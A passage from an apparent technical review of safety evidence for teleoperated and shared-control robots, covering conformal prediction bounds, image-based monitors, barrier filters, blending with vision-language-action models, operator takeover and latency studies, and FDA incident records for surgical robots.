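| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: leave the area near an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

Rule satisfaction rose by 39.5 percentage points on average, although the article's abstract gives 43.8. Pass rates do not measure the severity of violations, and the worst violations hardly changed for four of the six rules. The retrained driver left the track for too long in only one run, but that run was as bad as the worst one before retraining. The average violation of the acceleration rule became more severe because retraining had removed mainly the mild ones.

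With one failure in 100 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7%. This bound applies only to one empty track under fixed conditions, where the runs differ only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Sakano and colleagues say that their method does not address rare events or whether the runs cover enough situations. ROVER is therefore better at finding faults in a controller than at showing that the controller is safe. For example, no assessor would approve a robot because it had improved to lingering near obstacles in a third of its runs.

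### Conformal prediction

Clean-run bounds treat a run as either a success or a failure. Conformal prediction instead puts a bound on the size of an error. Suppose a learned depth estimate supplies the distance between the example instrument and the wall, and nobody can say how wrong the estimate may be. An engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Run the system 99 times with an accurate reference measurement alongside.
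2. In each run, record the largest amount by which the estimate exceeded the true distance.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For an error allowance of 5%, use the 95th smallest as the bound.

The reason for choosing the 95th is a matter of counting. The next run adds one more error, making 100. If the new run is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. In that case it doesn't exceed the 95th smallest calibration error. For $n$ calibration runs and an allowance $\alpha$, the rank is

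$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

If the 95th smallest error is 0.7 mm, the safety filter can subtract 0.7 mm from every reading. Conformal prediction thus supplies the error bound that the filter's proof had to assume, but the bound may fail in one operation out of 20.

The method requires the 100 runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This fails if the new run differs systematically from the calibration runs, for example because it takes place in another hospital. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution. The depth network can be arbitrarily bad, but a bad network produces a large bound.

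A 95% guarantee is also an average, in two ways that affect safety. It averages over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 runs, about one set in 20 gives a bound that holds in fewer than 91% of future runs, and the engineer can't tell whether theirs is one of them. The guarantee also averages over easy and difficult runs. If one operation in ten involves heavy bleeding, the bound could hold in only 59% of those operations and 99% of the others, and still hold in 95% overall.

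Bounding rare failures takes many runs here, as it does in ordinary trials. When $k$ is greater than $n$, there is no calibration error of the required rank and the method gives no finite bound. A finite bound needs at least 19 runs for an allowance of 5% and at least 999,999 for one in a million.

### Monitors that work from images

A run-time monitor can use such a bound to decide when to raise an alarm. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that estimate STL margins from images alone. They use past-time STL, in which "always" and "eventually" refer to a recent period, so they don't have to predict what will happen. They certify a moment as safe only if the estimated margin minus the conformal bound is positive. Otherwise, they report the moment as uncertain.

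One calibration can serve many rules, because combining rules with "and" or "or" means taking the minimum or maximum of their margins, which never increases the largest error. If every basic margin is wrong by at most 0.5, so is the margin of any rule built from them this way. An operator could therefore change the rules for a new mission without retraining the network. Recalculating the bound for the new rule alone makes it tighter and requires only the stored calibration errors.

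The team compared two designs. The rolling monitor estimates seven current margins, such as the clearance in front, and combines the estimates from recent moments. The direct monitor estimates 70 final values, one for each combination of margin, time window and operator. In a simulation of a robot crossing a road among three pedestrians, the rolling monitor had a smaller conformal bound for one-step windows, 0.21 compared with 0.33. For 16-step windows its bound was 2.25, four times that of the direct monitor, because the bound had to cover the worst error among many separate estimates.

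A more demanding test used recorded Waymo traffic, with 1,066 scenes for calibration and 567 for testing. Each scene lasted 8.8 s. The error allowance was 10%, and the rules required a quantity to have stayed within its limit for the last 0.4 s. The table gives results for the three quantities that Hoxha and colleagues class as safety-critical, $s$, $\tau$ and $h$. The shares of safe moments are calculated from their published rates.

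| Quantity | Moments truly safe | Violations certified as safe, direct | Violations certified as safe, rolling | Safe moments not certified, direct | Safe moments not certified, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 96% | 31.9% | 10.4% | 13% | 25% |
| $\tau$ | 62% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 52% | 75% |
| $h$ | 40% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 50% | 65% |

For $s$, the direct monitor certified almost a third of the violations as safe. This is compatible with its 90% guarantee because the guarantee limits the error rate over all moments, and violations of that rule make up only 4% of them. The wrong certificates therefore amount to about 1.3% of the total, and a monitor that always answered "safe" would have been right 96% of the time. A safety engineer needs to know the error rate among the dangerous moments, which the guarantee does not limit.

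The guarantee in the table applies to one randomly chosen moment in a scene. The team also calibrated for a stronger version, which requires the bound to hold throughout the scene in at least 90% of scenes. This eliminated the wrong certificates in the test, but the monitors certified so few moments that a robot that stopped whenever its monitor was uncertain would hardly move. For $\tau$, the direct monitor certified 4.3% of moments as safe and the rolling monitor 3.0%, although 62% were actually safe. For the three rules together, neither monitor certified any moments.

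The images were also easier to interpret than camera footage. In the crossing test, they were simulated overhead views of 64 by 64 pixels, with added fog, noise and compression. In the traffic test, software drew similar views from recorded vehicle positions. A remote operator's video has a different viewpoint, and an obstacle may hide the hazard completely.

### Thresholds for visual concepts

Kapoor and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the similarity threshold in their embedding temporal logic, which defines predicates by similarity to reference images. For each calibration demonstration, they record the lowest similarity to the reference among the frames where the concept is present. They then choose the threshold by rank, as above. With an allowance of 10%, in at least 90% of new demonstrations the monitor should recognise the concept in every frame where it is present.

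This guarantee limits how often the monitor misses the concept but not how often it detects it falsely, so it matters how the engineer defines the concept. If the concept is "the glass is at the edge", the guarantee limits missed hazards. If it is "the glass is safely in the middle", the guarantee limits false alarms, and the monitor may miss any number of hazards.

A conformal threshold can also be less cautious than an ordinary one. It raised the share of true events detected in the navigation task described earlier, but in a simulated pick-and-place task with a robot arm, it lowered that share from 99.9% to 88.3% for grasping and from 100% to 91.6% for placing. The ordinary threshold, chosen for the best F1 score, happened to detect nearly every event, while the conformal threshold was set to allow 10% of events to be missed and missed about that many.

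In three simulated manipulation tasks, the monitor's average F1 score was 0.82 with the ordinary threshold and 0.79 with the conformal one, which adds the statistical guarantee. The better of two existing methods, which look for images unlike those from successful runs, also scored 0.79, so the monitor had a small advantage only without the guarantee. On recordings of real arms, Kapoor and colleagues compared their monitor with a small vision-language model that was asked whether each phase of the task had been completed. The model's mean F1 score was 0.39, less than half the monitor's.

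### How much warning an alarm gives

Detection rates don't measure how much time an operator has to react. Neither of these teams measured warning time, and a past-time rule gives no forecast. Suppose a monitor checks the rule $d \ge 1$ for the example instrument and subtracts a conformal bound of 0.7 mm from the estimated distance. If the estimate is exact, the alarm comes when the instrument is 1.7 mm from the wall. At 20 mm/s, the instrument reaches the 1 mm limit 35 ms later. With a latency of 200 ms, an operator's command to stop would arrive too late even if the operator reacted instantly.

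To give a useful alarm, a monitor has to check a condition that includes the time to respond, such as the stopping condition. For a surgeon who needs 250 ms to react over a link with 200 ms of latency, braking had to begin 11 mm from the wall, and an estimation error of up to 0.7 mm raises that to 11.7 mm. With that threshold, the monitor would raise an alarm throughout most close work. Detection also takes time. In the suturing simulation, for example, the alarm for the dropped needle came late.

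### Uncertainty about what the operator means

While the monitors above assess the state of the world, *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal methods to the operator's commands. Its example is an assistive robot arm with seven joints, controlled by a joystick that moves along only two axes. A network must predict the seven joint velocities the person wants from the joystick position and the current state of the arm. Usually, more than one prediction is plausible. For example, someone who pushes the joystick towards a cup may intend to grasp it by the rim or by the handle.

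The network outputs its best guess, along with a lower and an upper limit for each joint velocity. These limits should contain the intended movement 90% of the time, but they often don't for a new person. The software therefore multiplies their width by a factor that depends on the errors so far. It also adjusts the error allowance after each step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t),$$

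where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the limits missed the intended movement and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the allowance by 0.0045, which widens the next limits, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

| Task and user | Intended movement within the limits, uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cup by the rim | 52.7% | 92.6% |
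| Reaching for an object directly | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Reaching for an object by long detours | 68.8% | 90.2% |
| Reaching, with unfamiliar joystick habits | under 10% | higher, but below 90% |

In the first three rows, a researcher demonstrated the movements and software worked out the joystick inputs. The last row covers one simulated user and three people new to this kind of control, who saw a robot movement and chose the input they would have given for it. None of them steered the arm live, and the tests didn't include a communication link.

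If the gap between the limits exceeds a chosen threshold, the software flags the command as uncertain, and the robot could then stop or ask the operator to clarify. In the tests with imprecise training demonstrations, the network's average error was 1.8 to 17 times as large for flagged commands as for the others. The flags don't reveal the cause of the uncertainty, however. A wide gap may mean that there are two sensible ways to grasp the cup, or just that the demonstrators moved carelessly in open space.

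The software flagged all but the first command from the person whose joystick habits differed most from the training data. This is statistically correct, but it leaves the operator with an assistant that never helps. The team had already raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 for the human users because their inputs were noisier. They didn't test what the robot should do after a flag.

The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. After $T$ steps, it allows the miss rate to differ from 10% by up to $181/T$. After 1,810 steps, the rate could still be between 0 and 20%. Getting within one percentage point takes 18,100 steps, or half an hour if the robot accepts ten commands a second. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and rely on their test results for shorter periods. Even in the long run, the guarantee covers only how often the operator's intention is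 recognised, so it offers no protection if the operator means to move the instrument into the wall.

### Is a probability enough?

A probability of failure is a reasonable target for a robot with a large learned component. Requiring proof currently means either excluding VLAs or proving something about a much smaller part of the system, as FEARL does. Trials also include faults that a proof's model leaves out, such as a camera fogging up, even if nobody anticipated them. Engineers already build safe machines from components that have failure rates, such as brakes and communication links.

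The main objection is that a probability refers to a particular distribution of situations, and remote operation keeps changing it. Curcio and colleagues note that conclusions from simulation-based testing depend strongly on how well the samples represent and cover operating conditions. At least three things can change after the trials:

- **The operator.** Zhao and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. With the same arm, task and network, the uncalibrated limits contained 68% of the intended movements of a user with familiar joystick habits and under 10% for the others.
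- **The site.** The retrained TurtleBot of Sakano and colleagues turned more often in a real room than it had in simulation.
- **The software.** Strictly, an updated network is a new robot with no clean runs. A hundred robots that need three weeks to complete three million runs would have little time left before a monthly update.

Operators may also steer differently once they rely on the safety system, as with the residual copilot. Maintenance records list a new camera, but they don't include this change in how operators steer.

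A small shift weakens a guarantee only slightly if the required probability is moderate. If the probability of any event differs by at most three percentage points between the calibration conditions and the new ones, a 95% conformal bound still holds at least 92% of the time. An engineer who wants 95% can calibrate for 98%. Hoxha and colleagues mention methods of this type as an option for changes of region or weather, but they didn't use them in their tests. The approach stops working for very rare failures. If the shift could be as large as a tenth of a percentage point, a failure rate of one in a million during trials could rise to about one in a thousand afterwards. Nobody can measure a shift that precisely, so trials alone can't support a claim of one in a million for a robot whose operators and sites vary.

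### Recalibration and its costs

Recalibrating for each new operator is the reply with the most direct experimental support here. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it restored coverage to about 90% for users who took unusual paths and greatly improved it for people with unfamiliar joystick habits. But the update rule depends on checking after each step whether the limits contained the movement the operator intended. The experiments used recordings for this check. During real work, the robot can't observe the intended movement, which is why it has to guess. A new operator would therefore need a session of labelled examples first, and another whenever their habits changed.

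Recalibration also lags behind a sudden change. The rule needs 23 consecutive misses to bring the allowance from 10% down to zero. At ten commands a second, that takes 2.3 s, in which the example instrument could travel 46 mm at full speed. The growing record of errors may widen the limits sooner, but it has less effect after a long period of accurate predictions, when most of the stored errors are small. Recalibration can follow an operator who gradually tires, but it can't protect tissue in the first seconds of an abrupt change, such as one surgeon taking over from another.

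Another reply is to use statistics only for quantities that nobody can derive, and proof for the rest. For the example instrument, those quantities would include the error in the distance estimate, the latency and the strength of the brake. Calibration runs could give a bound for each, and the braking proof would show that the instrument stays clear of the wall whenever all three bounds hold. If each bound fails in at most 5% of operations, all three hold in at least 85%. This makes the evidence easier to maintain, because a change of network provider affects only the latency bound and a new camera only the distance bound. But rare failures are no easier to rule out. To reach one failure in a million operations, each of the three bounds would have to fail less than once in three million, and each would need about three million calibration runs.

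## Experiments with human operators

An operator may behave differently after an engineer adds a safety filter, unlike a brake, which works the same way and whose strength can be bounded with calibration runs. Several of the systems described earlier also use the operator as a safeguard by returning control when the software is uncertain. Experiments with people show how far that is justified.

### A barrier filter in virtual reality

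Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, tested a barrier filter with human operators. The filter, BarrierIK, is part of the arm's inverse kinematics, the calculation that turns a desired hand position into joint angles. Before the filter runs, the software takes a weighted average of the operator's target position and its own, like the one Kokkinis and colleagues used. The software's target gets less weight when the two targets are far apart. The filter has to come after this step because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the operator steers left around a post and the software steers right, the average leads straight into the post.

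Ten people with a mean age of 28 used handheld controllers to operate a simulated arm with seven joints. They had to pick up three cubes among obstacles and put them in a basket. The team compared three ways of handling obstacles: ignoring them, adding a penalty for closeness that the software could trade against other goals, and enforcing the barrier. The team tested each method with and without blending, which made six conditions. Each person completed five trials per condition, with the conditions in random order. A trial failed if it took over three minutes, involved more than five collisions, or ended with a cube outside the workspace.

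In most conditions, about 80% of trials succeeded. Blending with the penalty had a lower success rate, which varied more between people. Its completion times were the shortest, but only because they excluded failed trials. Blending led to more collisions unless the barrier was active, and the fewest collisions occurred with the barrier and no blending. Part of the barrier's benefit was therefore to offset collisions that blending had added.

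When participants ranked the conditions, one group preferred direct control with no assistance or obstacle avoidance, and the other preferred blending with the barrier. These two conditions also had the best ratings for workload, sense of control and perceived safety. Participants felt comparatively safe under direct control even though it gave no protection against collisions, so an operator's feeling of safety is poor evidence for a safety case. The differences in the combined ratings were not statistically significant, and Guler and colleagues describe them only as trends.

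The barrier didn't prevent every collision. In 40 computer-driven runs past a shelf, the arm averaged 16.8 collisions when using the barrier, 19.3 when using the penalty and 44.1 when using neither. Among moving obstacles, it averaged 2.1 with the barrier and 1.6 with the penalty. Contacts were shorter and shallower with the barrier. Collisions occurred because the software updates the joint angles in separate steps and uses a straight-line estimate of how each step changes the clearance. When the true change is curved, the arm can briefly enter an obstacle. The filter also ignores the obstacles' speed. Avoiding obstacles with the barrier also made the joints move less smoothly. Joint jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 15% higher than with the penalty in the shelf scene and 62% higher among moving obstacles.

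### Blending with a vision-language-action model

BarrierIK's assistance came from hand-written rules about the objects. In SAPS, Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of weighted average to combine the operator's command with that of the VLA π0.5. They compared three rules for the VLA's share, α, while the operator is steering. Takeover sets it to 0, so the operator has full control. Equal blending sets it to 0.5. The agreement rule uses the angle θ between the two commands:

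$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}.$$

The VLA's share is 99.75% if the commands point the same way, 50% if they are perpendicular and 0.25% if they are opposed.

Fourteen able-bodied people did two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them did two on a physical arm, which they watched through a webcam. The physical tasks were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, with a limit of 50 s. Participants weren't told which method was active.

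| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the physical arm | Workload on the physical arm (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – |
| Operator alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41.2 |

On the physical arm, every combination of operator and VLA control beat either one alone, and operators steered less than half the time. In simulation, blending the two equally gave no benefit, probably because one task required operators to counteract the VLA for a long time.

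A man with quadriplegia, who had long experience with robot arms, also tried the system at home. On the physical arm, blending cut his task times by 15.5% and did not change his success rate. But he preferred to steer alone and rated that as less work.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure or guarantee any safety property. They ended a physical run if an object fell over, but they don't report these runs separately from other failures. They acknowledge that blending the operator's and the VLA's commands may steer the robot into an obstacle when the two choose different ways around it.

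Two features of the blending rules also raise safety concerns. First, the VLA has full control whenever the operator lets go of the joystick. If the software treated missing commands as zero input, a broken link would also give the VLA full control, and the robot would violate the lost-command rule. Second, under the agreement rule, an operator can't slow the arm by steering more gently in the same direction. If the VLA commands 10 mm/s and the operator commands 2 mm/s, the arm moves at 9.98 mm/s.

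Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, combine the commands inside the VLA instead. The same model, π0.5, produces actions by starting with random numbers and refining them in steps. Assistron adds a pull towards the operator's command $u$ at each step, so that the result approximates a sample from

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a).$$

Here $p(a)$ is the VLA's distribution over actions, and $p(u \mid a)$ is high when the command is close to the action. If the VLA gives substantial probability to both ways around a post, a command to the left makes the left path more likely, whereas averaging could produce a path into the post.

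A small network checks wrist-camera images for signs that the gripper is about to grasp or release something. If the vision-language-action (VLA) model is also about to move the gripper, the software holds the gripper and asks the operator to steer. The network classified 81.2% of test images correctly, so the software may not ask for help every time it is needed, but the operator can step in at any moment.

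In Song and colleagues' experiment, seventeen novices rearranged a table by opening a drawer and moving four objects. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks with Assistron and 96.3% with a joystick alone, while the VLA alone, working from their spoken instructions, completed 13.7%. The task took 325 s on average with Assistron and 306 s with the joystick, but participants were active for only 56.5% of the time with Assistron. They reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick, but also less trust. The experiment didn't measure collisions or contact forces. Assistron can't exclude unsafe actions because it only changes how probable each action is, so a barrier filter would still have to check the resulting action.

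### Taking over when automation fails

An operator who serves as a safeguard must notice a problem, understand it and act. Most measurements of how long this takes come from drivers sitting in the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 s across studies, averaging 2.72 s. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one.

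A remote operator may need longer to take over than a driver in the car. Mutzenich (2022) argues in a doctoral thesis that remote operators inevitably have less awareness of the situation than someone in the vehicle. Even at the average takeover time for in-car drivers, a car at 35 mph travels 43 m before the driver has taken over. A one-way latency of 250 ms adds only another 4 m, so a faster network would barely shorten the total distance.

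Operators also make mistakes. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analyses 14,292 km of remote driving in Las Vegas by 25 trainees of Vay, the firm where Hans works. A safety driver in the car had to correct a trainee's error 183 times, about once every 78 km or 3.5 hours. This count excludes technical faults and errors by other road users. In 104 of these cases, without the correction, the car would have committed a minor traffic violation or forced others to react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car.

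Late braking for signs was a common cause of interventions, and 11 of 19 remote drivers in a survey called braking a challenge. They couldn't feel the car slow down and had to judge speed and distance from screens. Interventions became much rarer over the first 400 km of experience and then levelled off. All the driving was in daylight and dry weather on streets with a 35 mph limit, so the intervention rate could be higher in other conditions.

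In clinical telesurgery, the person who takes over is usually beside the patient. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* describes a second console from which a local surgeon could take control immediately. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports a series of five operations in which a disconnected cable interrupted the commands once, and the bedside surgeon took over. This safeguard requires a qualified surgeon at both ends.

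### Performance under latency

In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) added latency to a surgical robot while operators moved small objects between pegs, a standard training exercise. The robot's own latency was 150 ms.

| Added latency | Task completion rate | Mean time | Instrument path | Average speed | Workload (maximum 60) |
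|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 100% | 127 s | 124 cm | 9.8 mm/s | 8 |
| 300 ms | 93% | 148 s | 142 cm | 9.7 mm/s | 28 |
| 600 ms | 68% | 202 s | 188 cm | 9.3 mm/s | 47 |
| 900 ms | 36% | 280 s | 255 cm | 9.2 mm/s | 60 |

The average speed fell by only 6%, although the path doubled in length. Operators therefore didn't compensate for latency by moving much more slowly overall, and the instrument made many unnecessary movements, any of which could make it touch tissue in a real operation. A display that predicted the instrument's position raised the completion rate at 900 ms to 50%, half the rate at 5 ms. The statistics imply only three workload ratings per condition, and at 900 ms all of them were at the top of the scale.

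Surgeons have not agreed on a limit for latency. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites simulator studies in which remote surgery was feasible below 200 ms and operators failed to complete the task above 800 ms.

Driving results conflict at shorter delays. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive a simulated city route with delays of 50 and 150 ms. They expected the longer delay to degrade driving but found no significant effect on safety, efficiency or workload. An earlier study by Musicant and others on simulated rural roads had found more sharp steering at 150 ms than at 50 ms, and more still at 250 ms. With 29 participants, the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that 150 ms is harmless. The harm is clear at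 500 ms. In an experiment by Brudnak, summarised by Musicant and colleagues, drivers slowed by 30% and strayed about two and a half times as far from their path.

Most of these trials used a constant delay, which is easier to adapt to than a changing one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work indicating that operators tolerate small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* recorded a delay of a few seconds about every five minutes over a satellite link, possibly when the connection switched satellites. Adapting to a constant 300 ms delay gives an operator no practice in handling these longer, intermittent delays.

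### Fighting the filter and relying on it

A safeguard can work as its proof requires and still change the operator's behaviour for the worse. For example, the operator may fight it. Suppose an operator wants an instrument to move forward at 5 mm/s while the software commands 5 mm/s backwards. If the two commands are averaged with equal weight, the operator has to command 15 mm/s forward to get the desired speed. If the software then switches to 5 mm/s forward while the operator is still commanding 15 mm/s, the instrument moves at 10 mm/s, twice the speed the operator wanted.

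A hard filter prevents this surge near a wall as long as its measurements are right. But an operator used to being held back may keep pushing at full speed. If a sensor error then makes the measured distance jump from 1 to 3 mm, the barrier filter on the robot permits 9 mm/s, and the instrument immediately moves towards the wall. The error would have been harmless if the operator had let go. Frustrated operators might also switch the filter off, as some of Guler and colleagues' participants would presumably have liked to do.

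The operator may instead rely on the filter and take less care. Suppose an operator working alone makes a dangerous error in one task out of 100, and the filter misses one such error in 100. If the two failures are independent, an error gets through once in 10,000 tasks. If relying on the filter makes the operator err ten times as often, an error gets through once in 1,000 tasks. The failures may also not be independent, because smoke or a dirty lens can cause the operator and the filter's perception to fail at the same time.

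None of the three shared-control experiments measured reliance. To do so, researchers would have to let people work with a reliable safeguard for a long time and then disable it without warning in a simulator. The lower trust in Assistron suggests that novices don't rely on such a system at first, but trust could grow with each successful task.

### Limits of small and short studies

An experiment with ten participants can easily miss an uncommon habit. If none of the ten fights the filter dangerously, up to 26% of all operators might still do so, by the same 95% confidence calculation used for trials without a failure. With 29 participants, that upper limit is 10%.

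The sessions were also short. Guler and colleagues gave participants three minutes to practise and at most 15 minutes in each condition. The 400 km over which Vay's trainees improved most took about 18 hours at their average speed. A short study therefore measures beginners and can't show how they perform after months, when they are more skilled but perhaps also complacent.

Participants also often differ from the intended operators. Ichihara and Miura (2025), in *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, studied suturing under delay with eight students who had no medical training, whereas the Chinese telesurgery trial required surgeons to have done at least 500 robot-assisted operations. People may also be less careful in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025), which reports a simulator experiment on latency in remotely operated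 vehicles, concluded that researchers still need to study remote operation in real settings.

### Operator quantities that a proof could use

The stopping condition has a place for the operator in its latency term τ. *End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* divides the delay between an event and the remote driver's response taking effect into three parts:

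$$L = T_{\text{video}} + T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{reaction}}.$$

The last part includes the person's and the vehicle's reaction times. Most experiments report means for these parts, but a proof requires upper bounds, and even a measured maximum can be too low. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found steering delays of up to 750 ms in about 250 s of driving and judged the system safe only below 20 km/h, but a longer test might have shown a longer delay.

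A designer can replace the measured bound on human reaction time with a timer. The robot requests help and waits for, say, 3 s. If the operator does not respond in that time, the fallback controller takes over. The designer must prove that the fallback can still keep the robot safe at the end of the wait, and the proof then holds however slow the operator is. Measured reaction times are used only to predict how often the fallback will have to act.

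Software on the robot can likewise cap the operator's speed, as in the reachability example, so a proof doesn't have to rely on measured speeds either. The rate at which operators make wrong decisions has no such cap. An engineer could include this rate in a probabilistic operator model like the one Jansen and colleagues used, but Vay's figures show that it depends on experience, so the engineer would need to measure it separately for beginners and experts, with the safeguard in place.

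## Records of deployed systems and tests of attacks

Experiments with a few dozen operators can't show how often an instrument breaks or a power supply fails in years of use. Hospital records cover millions of operations, most of them with Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot. The surgeon sits at a console and teleoperates instruments inside the patient. The console is usually in the same operating theatre, so these records contain little about long communication links.

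### Fourteen years of incident reports

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, 2016) analysed reports from 2000 to 2013 in a public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. They wrote a program to sort the free-text descriptions and reviewed its results by hand. They found 10,624 events, including 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, so there was roughly one report per 164 operations.

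A death report doesn't mean the robot caused the death. In a manual review of 86 deaths, half of the reports cited the inherent risks of surgery, 7% cited mistakes by the surgical team and 31% gave no cause. The robot was implicated more often in injuries, with 62% of 410 injury reports involving a device malfunction.

Manufacturers and distributors, who are legally required to report, submitted about 98% of the reports, and the rest were voluntary. Many failures still seem to go unreported. The database contains a malfunction for 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that studied their own robots found an average rate of 3%. *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* (Ogihara, Omata and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate close to the hospital average in a more recent series, with problems in the robot or its instruments in 15 of 544 operations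 (2.8%).

The manufacturer's own records give a more reliable count of total operations. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, analyzes all 1,835,192 operations with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. The robot issued at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45% of them. Surgical teams aborted 0.07% of the operations and switched to another technique in 0.05%.

The FDA reports may miss many aborted operations. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025 and a rate of 2.1 aborted operations per 100,000. The manufacturer's records imply 70 per 100,000. The two analyses may define an aborted operation differently, but a 33-fold difference is hard to explain without underreporting.

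Trends are even less reliable. The overall rate fell from 609 reports per 100,000 operations in the first analysis to 420 in the second, but the two rates may not be comparable. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted only American operations in the first, while the 15.9 million operations in the second look like a worldwide total. Reporting habits also change. In 2013 the rate reached about 1,000 per 100,000, probably in part because the manufacturer had changed how it reported broken cables and the press had covered the robot's safety.

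Comparisons between robots have similar problems. Hsieh and Huang found that reported injuries were 29.9 times as frequent with the da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi. The SP may be more dangerous, but surgeons may also use it for different operations or report its problems more often. For this reason, *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026), which uses the same FDA database to study devices that remove blood clots, treats its results only as relative rankings. It also warns that the tendency to report varies between manufacturers.

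Software updates can also make a record out of date. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* cites a series in which the newer Hugo robot had technical failures in 14% of operations, compared with 0.5% for the da Vinci. In March 2024 Hugo's manufacturer released an update that addressed many of the reported problems, so the 14% rate may no longer apply.

### Which safeguard could have helped

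The table lists Alemzadeh and colleagues' main categories of malfunction. The last column is an inference from their descriptions, not their own classification. Some reports belong to more than one category.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Safeguard that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | None in software (mechanical) |
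| Damaged tip covers or electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | None in software (electrical) |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | Proof or filter, for some unwanted movements |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | The robot's own monitor had already acted |
| Video problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | Monitor |
| Other, such as damaged cables and power supplies | 5,092 | 55 | 1 | Mostly none in software |

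About 80% of the malfunction reports, and a similar share of the injuries they describe, fall outside the three categories where software safeguards might have helped. Verifying the controller can't prevent insulation from burning through. Inspection, better materials and earlier replacement of instruments would probably have prevented more of these injuries than any method described so far.

System errors are alarms from the robot's existing safety mechanisms, which stop it when it can't recover by itself. In 62% of these cases the team had to switch to another technique, and in 25% it rescheduled the operation. Once the robot had detected a fault and stopped, the patient's safety depended on the surgical team. In one case, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team couldn't clear. The surgeon chose to continue the robotic procedure and work the camera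 by hand. The operation became very long and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also list inadequate training and troubleshooting among the causes, which are organisational failures.

A filter is most relevant to the surgeon's errors. Five of the 15 deaths during operations followed accidental cuts or punctures. Alemzadeh and colleagues propose barriers that keep instruments out of parts of the workspace, and monitors that warn the team of developing problems. A barrier would have prevented the five deaths only if the robot had been given the location of the organ or vessel.

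It is hardest to tell how many failures a proof of the control design would have prevented. "Unintended operation" includes movements the surgeon didn't command, instruments that didn't respond, and instruments the robot failed to recognise. An unwanted movement could come from a design error, which a proof might expose, or from a broken sensor, which would violate the proof's assumptions. The reports rarely contain enough detail to tell which. Even a lawsuit may not establish the cause. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a robot arm reportedly moved spontaneously and cut a patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and was settled for $700,000.

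Keenan and colleagues found that most malpractice claims concern human error, whereas 88% of the FDA reports concern technical problems. Neither source gives the true proportion of each, because people send reports about devices to the FDA and usually sue over the conduct of surgeons and hospitals. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* covers 139 reports on four joint-replacement platforms, which are not remotely operated, and classifies 35 under usability and human factors and only seven under software or computer failure.

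### Remote surgery, remote driving and learned controllers

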